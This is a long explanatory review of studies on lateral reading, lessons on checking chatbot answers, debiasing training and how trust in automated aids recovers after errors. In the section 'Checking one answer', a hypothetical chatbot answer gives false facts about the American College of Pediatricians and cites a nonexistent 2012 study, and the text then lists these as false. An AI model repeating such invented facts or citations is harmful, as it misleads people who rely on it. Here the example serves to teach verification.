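In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 first-year Stanford University students evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants had ten minutes to compare articles on school bullying from two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. But the College's website has an official-looking logo, and its article has an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name.

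All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't commit to either, and 60% of the students chose the College.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds and looked elsewhere for information about the organisation. One left after eight seconds, read the College's Wikipedia entry, and returned to the article about a minute later knowing what the group stood for. Nine of the students never left the site. People who stayed could judge the article only by what the College had chosen to put there. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, mostly citing them as a reason to trust the article.

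Lateral reading also takes some skill at searching. One historian tried to find out who was behind a website about the minimum wage, but her search returned only pages from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site's own research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created the site. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, compared with six historians and 40% of students.

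The researchers chose websites that looked more neutral than they were, so the fact-checkers' advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary websites. The fact-checkers also had years of practice, and the comparison can't show whether other people could learn to do the same.

### Six lessons in high school

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested whether teenagers could learn lateral reading in ordinary classrooms. In an American school district, 271 students had six lessons of about an hour over three months in a compulsory government course, while another 228 followed the usual curriculum. The researchers randomly assigned groups of students, not individuals, to the lessons.

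In one lesson, the teacher first shows how little the class can learn about the Against Malaria Foundation from its website. The site looks simple and asks for money, which might make students suspicious. The students then search elsewhere and find that independent reviewers rate the charity highly. Next, they check a post by a doctor with 280,000 followers the same way and find that regulators have repeatedly warned him about illegal claims for his products. Unlike many lessons on AI errors, this one gives students practice in both accepting and rejecting sources.

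Students who had the lessons improved significantly more than the others. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that their scores had doubled by the end of the semester, but they still earned only half the possible points. The end-of-semester test doesn't show how much they remembered the following year.

The test also stayed close to what the students had practised. In one task, they judged a climate-change website from an organisation sponsored by fossil-fuel companies, and the earlier test had included a task of the same kind. In four of the six tasks, the source deserved doubt, so students could have earned some points through general suspicion. In the other two, they had to choose the more trustworthy of two sources, so suspicion of both would not have helped.

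CTRL-F, a seven-hour Canadian course (Education Week, 2023), has a longer follow-up. CIVIX, which runs the course, reports in its summary *The Evidence* that students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% of the time a week after it, with no decline at six weeks. The published study, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023), had 2,278 students, of whom 994 took the delayed test. If the teachers who arranged that test were also the keenest on the course, retention would look better than it was.

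### What changes with a chatbot

Lateral reading saves time because a website's faults tend to have a common cause. Once readers know who runs the College, they know what to expect from all its pages. A chatbot gives right and wrong answers in the same style, and looking up its reputation reveals at best an average error rate, so people have to check individual claims. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. If an answer makes ten claims and each takes 90 seconds to check, checking them all takes 15 minutes.

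References are even less useful as a sign of quality in chatbot answers. The historians were looking at real references, mostly to articles in scientific journals. A chatbot can invent a reference, complete with a real journal and plausible authors, or cite a real article that doesn't support the claim. Web search doesn't remove the problem, because chatbots that have it still give wrong answers.

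People may check a chatbot's answers with another AI, such as a second chatbot or the summary above a list of search results. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked an AI with access to web search whether 55 news items were real or fake, and it got six wrong.

A second AI is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will give the same wrong answer to 1% of questions, and about one in 82 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If the second chatbot repeats half of the first one's errors, about one in 18 will be wrong. Chatbots that were trained on the same web pages, or find the same pages when they search, may well share errors. Asking the same chatbot whether it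 is sure is probably an even weaker check.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a head teacher asks a chatbot whether her school's anti-bullying programme should give special attention to gay pupils. The chatbot replies that paediatricians advise against it, citing the American College of Pediatricians. It says the College has 64,000 members and publishes the journal Pediatrics, and that a 2012 study in the journal found that such programmes increase bullying. This answer is hypothetical, but the College is easy to confuse with the American Academy of Pediatrics, which does publish Pediatrics.

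The head teacher starts by splitting the answer into claims that can be true or false separately:

| Claim | What she finds outside the chat |
|---|---|
| The College has 64,000 members | False: the Academy does |
| The College publishes Pediatrics | False: the Academy does |
| The College advises schools not to focus on any one group | True, according to its own article |
| A 2012 study in Pediatrics found that such programmes increase bullying | The journal has no such study |

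If she has time for only two checks, she should find out who the College is and whether the study exists, because those answers are the most likely to change her decision. The exact number of members matters only because it makes the College look like the profession's main representative.

She searches for the College's name, as the fact-checkers did. Searching for the chatbot's whole sentence would be more likely to return pages that repeat the same mistake. She reads in an encyclopedia entry that the College is a splinter group, and follows the entry's links to a newspaper report to confirm this. If the newspaper had taken its information from the encyclopedia, the two would count as one source.

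She looks for the study in the journal itself. If she finds an article with the right title, she still has to read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. If she can't find it, she no longer has the only evidence the chatbot gave that such programmes don't work, though this doesn't prove that they do.

She can keep the third claim, which is correct, but it no longer represents what most paediatricians think. A person who rejected the whole answer after finding one mistake would also lose accurate information.

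If the head teacher checked every claim in the chatbot's answer, she would still miss what it left out. The answer doesn't mention that studies have repeatedly found that gay pupils face more bullying than their classmates. If she never learns this, she makes an omission error. To avoid it, she has to search for her original question as well as for the claims in the answer. Lessons that start from a chatbot's text could easily neglect the search for the original question.

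### Knowing, intending and checking

People can know how to check an answer and still not check it. Brodsky and colleagues found that before the CTRL-F course, students said they preferred some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. A questionnaire about intentions would therefore have overstated how prepared the students were.

Some studies of chatbot courses measure outcomes other than whether people check answers. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) describes a trial of a school module with 111 secondary students in East Asia. The trial measured how the module affected the students' ability to write prompts and their confidence in using AI for future learning. Students could improve on both without becoming less likely to accept wrong answers.

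Evidence of what people did on a real task is better. According to CIVIX, the researchers who tested CTRL-F gave students real examples to judge and inferred from their answers which strategies they had used. But someone can try to check a source and still not learn what is wrong with it, as the historian's failed search shows.

Measuring overreliance directly requires counting the errors people accept. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and measured how far these affected the work people handed in. Participants could also use a search engine on the same screen. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes how the 77 participants differed. Those who relied on the chatbot least had made sure they understood the task. Those who relied on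 it most tended to skip this step, copy whole paragraphs, and accept false information even after hesitating over it.

A warning would add little for people who hesitated, because they already had doubts. They needed to act on those doubts, for example by opening the search engine before copying the paragraph. However, the study involved no training. People who read a task carefully may be more careful in other ways too, so teaching everyone else to read the task first might not make them as hard to mislead.

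Few controlled studies have tested lessons on checking chatbot answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of French pupils by Clerc and others, found that a two-hour workshop improved how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. The researchers claim only a short-term effect, which they describe as the start of a habit rather than stable expertise. They also recommend teaching practical skills along with facts about how AI works, because pupils may know how to question an explanation but not do so when a chatbot sounds confident.

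In contrast, Puppart and Aru's short lesson did not reduce the number of wrong ChatGPT recommendations that students followed. The French workshop may have worked better because it covered practical skills, or because the pupils' habits improved more than their ability to reject wrong answers. A trial that gave each kind of lesson to similar groups of students and counted the right and wrong answers they accepted could distinguish between these explanations.

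### A month of discussing news with an AI

People might also learn to judge claims by watching an AI do it. Rani and colleagues tested this with 67 adults from the United States and Britain, who took part in three sessions over four weeks. Each session had three stages:

1. People judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake.
2. They discussed each item with the AI, which used evidence from the web to argue for the correct answer, and then judged the item again.
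3. They judged new items without the AI.

The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items in the third stage was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all the decline came from fake items. People probably hadn't just become more inclined to call everything real, because their accuracy on the real items didn't rise.

Their accuracy at the start of a session is a better measure of what they had retained, because two weeks had passed since they last talked to the AI. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues attribute the steeper decline after the discussions to short-term dependence or tiredness. But the two declines may not differ, because if the estimates are independent, their margins of error imply that a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the true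 declines were equal.

The study found no evidence that people learned to spot fakes. But it had no comparison group, so it is only weak evidence that the AI made them worse at it. Trattner describes a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics that gives better evidence that using AI can reduce learning. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

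The news experiment can't measure automation bias either. Rani and colleagues removed the six items that the AI misjudged, so anyone who followed the AI got the right answer. When participants' first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when it was right, they kept it in 99%.

People's accounts of their own learning were a poor guide to their performance. Researchers classed 27% of participants as "progressive learners", who came to believe that the AI was teaching them. One said it had taught them to compare several credible sources, which is close to lateral reading. Another noticed that the AI had done the comparing and wrote, "I was fairly passive in this process". People heard the method described, but the AI's help left them little reason to practise it.

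### Correcting one belief

Conversations with an AI that aim to change a particular belief can have effects that last for months. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, asked 375 adults how strongly they believed 16 misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. They then randomly assigned each person to have a three-round conversation with an AI about their strongest misconception, read a textbook passage about it, or talk with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

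| Average belief in the strongest misconception, from 0 to 100 | Before | Right after | Ten days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the misconception | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Conversation about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After two months, people in the first two groups still believed their misconception less than people who had talked about something else, but the AI's advantage over the textbook was no longer statistically significant.

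The difference between the two conversation groups fell from 33 points to 18. About two-thirds of this drop came from the people who had talked about something else, whose belief in their misconception kept falling without a lesson. Corbett and Tangen had chosen each person's strongest misconception, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time. Without this group for comparison, they would have overestimated how much the conversation had helped.

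None of the activities had a significantly different effect on people's other misconceptions. People learned that a particular claim was false, but showed no sign of having become better at judging claims in general. A lasting correction is useful, but it won't protect people from a chatbot's mistakes on other subjects. The experiment also didn't measure whether people became more likely to check anything.

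### Lessons that still helped after a year

Guess and others (2020) found that a short media-literacy intervention improved how people responded to false claims. According to Trattner's summary of this kind of training, which also covers inoculation against misinformation, the effects faded within weeks or months in studies that tracked them. The Informed Health Choices trials are an exception. In these trials, people learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments through school lessons (Nsangi and others, 2020) or a podcast (Semakula and others, 2020), and both still helped a year later.

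Time spent on a subject is apparently a poor guide to what people will retain. The podcast, like the school lessons, had an effect after a year, so classroom teaching can't be essential. Participants in the news experiment had three 40-minute sessions over a month and showed no lasting improvement. Course length could still matter, since school lessons leave more time for repetition than a brief set of tips.

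The kind of practice may explain more. Students in the lateral reading courses ran the searches themselves, while the AI ran them for the people discussing the news. Trattner theorises that people retain mainly the checks they make themselves. This fits the CTRL-F result at six weeks, but a podcast gives listeners less chance to practise than a lesson does, so practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

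The rules also differed. Advice to look for odd shadows in a picture becomes less useful as image generators improve. A rule about evidence, such as "a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied", doesn't go out of date and applies to many subjects. A few such rules may also be easier to remember than a long list of warning signs. After the first version of their lateral reading lessons, Wineburg and colleagues decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly.

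These comparisons can only suggest explanations, because the courses also differed in their participants and tests. To separate the effect of length from that of practice, a researcher could teach the same rules in one hour or six, with half the people in each course working through examples and the other half only hearing about them. All four groups and an untrained group would judge chatbot answers a year later.

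Rules about evidence can also catch errors that lateral reading misses. In one of Trattner's examples, someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. If a chatbot made this claim and cited the trial, a person reading laterally might confirm that the trial exists and that the journal is reputable, and then accept the claim. Someone who knew the relevant rule would ask who took part in the trial. But they would still have to notice that the rule applied, and Trattner points out that people seldom do this in a new case unless prompted.

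## How long bias training lasts in other fields

Most experiments on automation bias test people within hours of training, and the longest delay in the failure-exposure experiments was a week. Studies of other biases have followed people for two or three months, and in one case for 16 months. Those people were mostly solving reasoning problems without an automated aid, so the results show how long a trained way of thinking can last, but are only indirect evidence of how long training against automation bias would last.

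### A statistical rule in a new subject

In 1991, the psychologists Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett published an experiment in which they taught students a statistical rule with examples from one subject, then tested them on another, immediately and after two weeks. They concluded that people already have abstract statistical rules and that training improves how they use them, largely regardless of which subject the examples came from.

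In *Statistical Reasoning*, a comment on the experiment, Ploger and Wilson (1991) accepted that the training had a significant effect but pointed out that most of the students still didn't apply it to the problems.

Both conclusions can be right. If training raises the share of students who use a rule from 20% to 40%, a large enough experiment would give clear evidence of transfer, but 60% of the trained students would still not use the rule. A hospital that needs nearly every doctor to catch a program's mistakes would care more about that 60%.

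### An hour's game against six biases

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested people two to three months after a single training session. A research agency of the US intelligence services paid for the study and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a video for about half an hour. Both the game and the video explained three of the biases and how to counter them.

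In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and had to make judgments from limited evidence, such as how to test a suspicion. After each of three levels, they learned how biased their judgments had been and practised on new problems with immediate feedback. The video had explanations, acted examples and advice, but no practice or feedback.

The researchers measured bias before the training, right after it, and online 8 weeks later (first experiment) or 12 weeks later (second experiment). About 80% of the people who completed the first session took the online test. The table gives the reduction in bias as Cohen's d, which expresses a change in standard deviations and differs from the d′ used for discrimination. Researchers usually call a Cohen's d of 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

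| Bias | Game, right after | Game, later | Video, right after | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others (bias blind spot) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explaining behaviour by character and neglecting the situation | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Favouring evidence for what one believes (confirmation bias) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Giving too much weight to the first number one sees (anchoring) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
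| Assuming that others think and feel as one does (projection) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Judging probability by resemblance (representativeness) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The first three biases are from the first experiment. In each experiment, about three-quarters of the reduction in bias from the games remained at the later test, averaged over the three biases.

The training's effects lasted much better for some biases than for others. Representativeness errors, which people can often avoid by applying a definite statistical rule, stayed low with either kind of training. Confirmation bias is probably the closest of the six to automation bias, because the remedy for both is to look for evidence against an answer one already has. The game's effect on confirmation bias roughly halved in eight weeks. The anchoring results may mean little, since Korteling and colleagues judged the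 questionnaire too inconsistent to measure that bias.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so all these figures compare people with their own earlier scores. Some of the improvement may come from taking the same kind of test repeatedly. In a later study of similar games, people who watched an unrelated video also improved, though less than those who played. The game's advantage over the training video is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that personal feedback and practice explain this advantage, but the game also took twice as long.

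In the first experiment, the researchers tested six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught people about only three of them. Right after the game, the effect was about the same on the taught forms (0.78) and the untaught ones (0.79). Eight weeks later, it had fallen to 0.24 on the taught forms but only to 0.65 on the untaught ones. This difference is hard to explain. If people had learned a general principle, the effect should have lasted about equally well on both, and if they had memorised particular lessons, it should have lasted better on the taught forms. Familiarity with the test could have raised some scores more than others. Some of the supposedly untaught forms may also have been taught. The 2015 paper appears to count a well-known card puzzle among the untaught forms, while a later paper on the same game lists it as one of the three things the game teaches.

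People's knowledge of the biases faded faster than their improvement in avoiding them. The researchers also tested whether people could recognise each bias and tell it from the others. At the follow-up, 37% to 54% of the gain on that test remained, depending on the experiment and the type of training. The video taught this knowledge better than the game but reduced bias less overall, so a trainer who tested only this knowledge would have chosen the less effective training for reducing bias.

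### A business case that nobody announced

People who take a bias test two months after a course on bias know what the test is about. Daniel Kahneman, one of the founders of research on cognitive biases, argued that training may help people correct a bias when something prompts them to, but not in ordinary life, where they get no such prompt.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this with 290 graduate students at a French business school. The students played the game about the missing neighbour in sessions spread over 20 days. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses, with a different teacher, some before playing the game and others after. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

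In the case, the student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. Racing looks profitable unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, but is inconclusive on its own. A second graph shows the temperatures of the races without failures. A student must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

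Of the students who had played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the students who had not played it. That is one better decision for every seven or eight students trained. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described trained students as 29% less likely to race. It now gives 19%, which matches the two percentages above.

The students chose their own sessions, so the keener ones may have played earlier. But the difference remained after Sellier and colleagues allowed for grades and scores on a test of reflective thinking. It was also larger among students who played within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. In this group, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the untrained.

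The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. The researchers compared 125 students who had played up to 11 days before the case with 57 who had played 43 to 52 days before it.

| Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.2% |
| Trained up to 11 days earlier | 56.8% |
| Trained 43 to 52 days earlier | 63.2% |

The two trained groups did not differ significantly, so the paper describes the effect as no weaker after the longer delay. But the group with the longer delay also did not differ significantly from the untrained students. It did nine points better than they did, but the true effect could be anything from a benefit of 24 points to a harm of six. The paper gives a narrower range for the difference between the two trained groups, but that range doesn't fit the other figures, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

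This experiment also has only one right answer, which is to withdraw. A course that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result, just as training that makes people suspicious of all advice lowers overreliance. The trained students were less confident in their decisions. The effect of training remained after the researchers controlled for confidence, but that doesn't rule out caution as the cause, because a student can be confident that the cautious choice is right. A second version of the case, in which the graphs showed that the engine was safe, would have distinguished caution from better judgment.

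The students' written reasons raise the same doubt. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it, and paid no more attention to temperature. The training may have made them less eager to defend the attractive option without making them better at finding evidence against it, although the reasons people write down after a decision are an imperfect record of how they made it. An AutoCAMS operator needs to be able to find such evidence.

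Korteling and colleagues raised a different objection. They suspect that students learned a "trick", to try to disprove a hypothesis whenever they have one to test, and that their broader tendency to favour what they already believe did not change. That trick would still be useful to a person who works with an automated aid, because a diagnosis on a screen is a hypothesis, and checking it well means looking for a reading that would disprove it.

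In an article on PsyPost, the researchers themselves cautioned that this was a single field experiment that others still had to replicate.

### Twelve studies

Korteling and colleagues screened 52 studies for their review and kept 12, which described 17 experiments. Two of the 12 tested people after four weeks, the racing study after up to seven weeks, and the other nine after eight or 12 weeks.

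Eleven of the 12 studies used a game or a video, and most of those dealt with some of the same six biases from intelligence analysis, so the evidence is less varied than one might expect. Most of the games still reduced bias at the last test, but their advantage over videos did not last as well. In one study with two experiments, four of the five games in the first experiment beat the related video after eight weeks, but none of the three games in the second did after 12 weeks.

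The reviewers concluded that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. That is a fair judgment of the research, but it doesn't mean that the training fails. They were too harsh, though, in dismissing the racing study partly because only "about 19%" of the students showed transfer. That figure is the relative drop in the share who raced, not the share who benefited. Nobody can tell which students benefited, because each made the decision only once.

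Their search terms and criteria also excluded some relevant work, including studies of how to improve reasoning in general, such as Fong and Nisbett's. They warn that many failed attempts may have gone unpublished.

### Sixteen months after a university course

A newer study has a much longer follow-up. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared students in a semester-long critical thinking course with students in other introductory philosophy courses, 397 in all. The course taught five rules:

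- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Ignore money and effort that you can't recover.
- Compare an option with the best alternative, not with doing nothing.
- Don't expect a run of luck in independent events to even out.

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. For example, someone opens one of three envelopes, finds five dollars and takes it without looking in the other two. Once students had agreed, often in public, that this was a mistake, they spent the rest of the semester on cases in which the same mistake was less obvious. The teacher mixed problems for different rules, so students had to work out which rule applied. When they missed it, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

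The course reduced the first four biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect was still there 16 months later on new questions. An effect of 0.8 means that the average trained student does better than about 79% of untrained students. An earlier study by the same researchers found similar results 19 weeks after the course. The later study added a check on whether trained students had merely become more sceptical.

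Students chose to take these courses, and those who agreed to be retested 16 months later may have been the most interested. A semester of practice also does not always work, since students still expected luck to even out, contrary to the fifth rule. A shorter game that Korteling and colleagues reviewed also failed to correct this error.

### What the lasting courses had in common

Practice with feedback is the most obvious feature that the games and the philosophy course shared, and it probably helps. Players generally did better than people who only watched a video. But some lessons last without practice. The video against representativeness bias still had a large effect after 12 weeks, and people who learned rules about health claims from a podcast still benefited after a year.

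Varied examples may also matter. The game taught confirmation bias through a logic puzzle, a question about baking a cake and a judgment of someone's personality. The philosophy teacher applied one rule to both capital punishment and exercise. In another of the reviewed studies, some people learned to spot similarities between situations that produce the same bias, while others learned only definitions and remedies. After four weeks, learning to spot similarities had improved a combined score for four statistical biases, though not any one of them separately.

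The best results also came from short rules that give a definite answer. "Ignore money that you can't recover" takes a few seconds to recall and applies in the same way to a cinema ticket and a factory. This may explain why two kinds of medical training had different results. A lesson that taught Brazilian residents what to look for when telling diseases apart still helped them a week later. A seminar on monitoring one's thinking, which Canadian medical students could use only after realising that something was wrong, made no measurable difference after three weeks.

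### From a rule to a decision about checking

These results give some reason to hope that a habit of looking for contrary evidence can last for months. But they are a poor guide to how often people would use it with an automated aid, because a question about sunk costs has a right answer, while whether to check an aid depends on how much time and effort checking takes.

Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 cases and a one-minute check always exposes the error. A user who checks everything spends 200 minutes for each error caught, which is worthwhile if the error would lose them a day's work but not if it would lose them an hour's. So someone who skips the check may have forgotten the training, or may have correctly judged that the check wasn't worthwhile. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their rules, noting that weighing every alternative makes no sense when choosing socks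 for the gym. They didn't need to account for this in their tests because every question called for reflection.

The measured effect of training also depends on the setting. On questionnaires about two other biases, the French students' training had effects of 0.50 and 0.63. On the racing case, which gave no hint that bias was the subject, the difference converts to roughly 0.33. The comparison is loose because the biases and measures differ, but it suggests that obvious tests of bias overstate how well people will avoid it when nothing reminds them to. Even the racing case was easier than many jobs with an automated aid, because the students had both graphs and no alarms or logging to attend to.

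An employer could narrow the gap by deciding in advance which cases doctors should check, such as every software diagnosis of cancer. Doctors would then have a fixed rule, much like the rules that students remembered for 16 months, and would not have to decide each time whether a check is worthwhile.

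## Why the benefits fade

People who complete a course on automation bias usually go back to an aid that is nearly always right. If they check it less after a few months, they may have come to trust it again, met so few errors that errors no longer affect what they do, decided that checking isn't worth the effort, or forgotten how or when to check. Each explanation leads to different predictions, which can help to tell them apart.

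### Correct advice rebuilds trust

Manzey and colleagues explain trust in an aid with two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice raises trust and reduces checking, and each time a person skips a check without harm, they become more likely to skip the next. Reichenbach and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness". In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and the person goes back to checking.

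A single failure should have a much stronger effect than a single success, but successes are far more common. A staged failure in a course triggers the negative loop once, and every correct answer the system gives at work then weakens its effect.

The idea builds on an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray (1992). *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes how people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, which they could control manually or leave on automatic. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after two faults, on trials 26 and 40 of the main experiment. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and any pump fault. Because trust carries over between trials in this model,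 a fault lowers it for several trials before it recovers.

Other work with simulated plants supports this. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials. Jieun Lee's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), reports that trust recovers when the machine then works without errors, although failures sometimes had little effect on trust.

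An aid's success or failure doesn't affect everyone's trust equally. Yang and colleagues had 75 adults identify which of two pictures they had seen earlier, first alone and then with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 decisions, people learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and right advice raised it more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. If the same is true of trainees, those who catch a staged error may lose less trust than those who fall for it, and those who most need the aid's help may regain trust fastest after the course.

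There is less evidence that checking falls as trust rises. In an experiment in his 1992 dissertation, John Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. But in AutoCAMS, students' trust recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses while their checking stayed near its maximum. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work, so two hours may have been too short for checking to decline.

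### How quickly an estimate recovers

Trattner's 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, contains a formula for how people combine what they have heard about an aid with what they see it do:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability people were told about, n is the number of verdicts they have seen since, and m is the number of those that proved right. The weight they give the original statement is κ, measured in verdicts. Someone with a κ of 10 gives the statement as much weight as ten verdicts they have seen themselves.

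Suppose a trainer tells two people that an aid is right 90% of the time. One gives the statement a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 100.

| Perceived reliability | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| After the briefing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After 40 correct verdicts | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| After 40 correct verdicts and one error | 0.96 | 0.92 |

After 40 correct verdicts, the person with the lower κ expects the aid to err once in 50 cases, down from once in ten, while the other still expects an error about once in 14. The effect of a course might therefore last longer if people found its figures more credible. The general notice that an assistant can make mistakes includes no error rate. Trattner suggests that if the notice acts like a stated rate with little weight, its effect will be small and will fade as people see correct answers.

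The formula also shows that losing trust faster than gaining it is not necessarily an overreaction. Someone who thinks an aid is right 95% of the time expects 19 correct answers for every error, so it takes 19 correct answers to cancel out one error. That is close to the roughly twenty correct diagnoses that made up for one failure in AutoCAMS. The match may be a coincidence, because the students rated their trust on a ten-point scale rather than estimating a percentage.

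Trattner assumes that people find out after each verdict whether it was right. At work, they may count an error they missed as a success. Suppose an aid that is right 90% of the time makes four errors in 40 cases. A person with a κ of 10 who notices all four will still put its reliability at 0.90, but one who notices only one error will put it at 0.96. People who check less also notice fewer errors, so their estimate can keep rising even if the aid does not improve.

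If correct advice undoes the training, the loss of benefit should depend on how many correct answers people see rather than on how much time passes. Over three months, people who use the aid a thousand times should end up checking its advice less than people who use it ten times, and people who don't use it should keep the full benefit.

### Errors too rare to affect behaviour

People may also know an aid's true error rate and still act as if it were lower. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students in Israel chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others could click on each of two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing.

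One of the six problems resembles the decision whether to check an aid, since checking means accepting a small, certain loss to protect against a rare, larger one. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes.

Hertwig and colleagues found two causes. Students drew only about 15 samples per problem, roughly seven from each button, and in small samples a rare outcome usually turns up less often than its probability suggests. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen recently. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

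When an aid is good, the number of cases a person has handled with it matters a lot. If the aid errs once in 100 cases, about 61% of people will encounter no error in 50 cases. A person needs about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering even one error, and still has to notice it. A course mostly describes errors, but on the job people learn from experience, so a person may leave the course willing to spend time on checks and gradually become willing to risk skipping them.

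Researchers disagree about how much of this is a bias. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that people simply haven't seen enough rare events, and the results of the loss problem fit that explanation fairly well. All 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 (46%) who had seen it at least as often as expected. With only 13 people, the difference between that 46% and the 36% who gambled after reading the description could easily be chance. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the effect goes beyond such sampling error.

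If the problem is only that people see too few errors, training them on a representative set of cases should solve it. But a larger sample will not be enough if people give too little weight even to the errors they have seen.

The AutoCAMS results also count against this explanation. Students who had met an early failure were still checking at the end of the session, after twenty correct diagnoses. If they had relied mainly on their last few cases, the failure should have stopped affecting them by then. However, these students had also been told to check every diagnosis, unlike the students choosing gambles.

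A researcher could separate this explanation from Trattner's formula by varying when errors occur. Suppose two groups each see 99 correct answers and one error, with the error at the start for one group and near the end for the other. The formula gives both groups the same final estimate because it counts errors without regard to their order. If recent cases matter more, the group with the late error should check more. This result would not rule out every trust-based account, because the effect of old faults also fades in Lee and Moray's model.

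Asking people how often the aid errs would help show whether they check less because they trust it or because rare errors carry too little weight in their choices. If trust is the cause, people who check less should also give a lower estimate of the error rate. Otherwise, their estimates may still be accurate.

### Less checking may be reasonable

A person who checks less may have made a sensible decision. Checking is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

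(1 − r) × d × L > c

In this rule, r is the aid's reliability, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the effort a check takes, in the same units as L. Suppose d is 0.8, L is 10 and c is 0.5.

- If the aid is right 90% of the time, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 units on average, so checking is worthwhile.
- If the aid is right 98% of the time, a check saves only 0.02 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.16 units, so it is not.

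With these numbers, checking stops being worthwhile once the aid is right more than 93.75% of the time. If a course taught people to check an aid that was right 90% of the time and the manufacturer then improved the aid to 98%, people would be right to stop checking. If they did, a researcher who counted checks would conclude that the training had faded.

Checking is also less worthwhile if people do it badly. If someone looks at the gauges without taking in the readings, d might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Checking an aid that is right 90% of the time would then save only 0.4 units, less than the effort it takes. Training people to check better could therefore make them check more often, even if it doesn't change their opinion of the aid.

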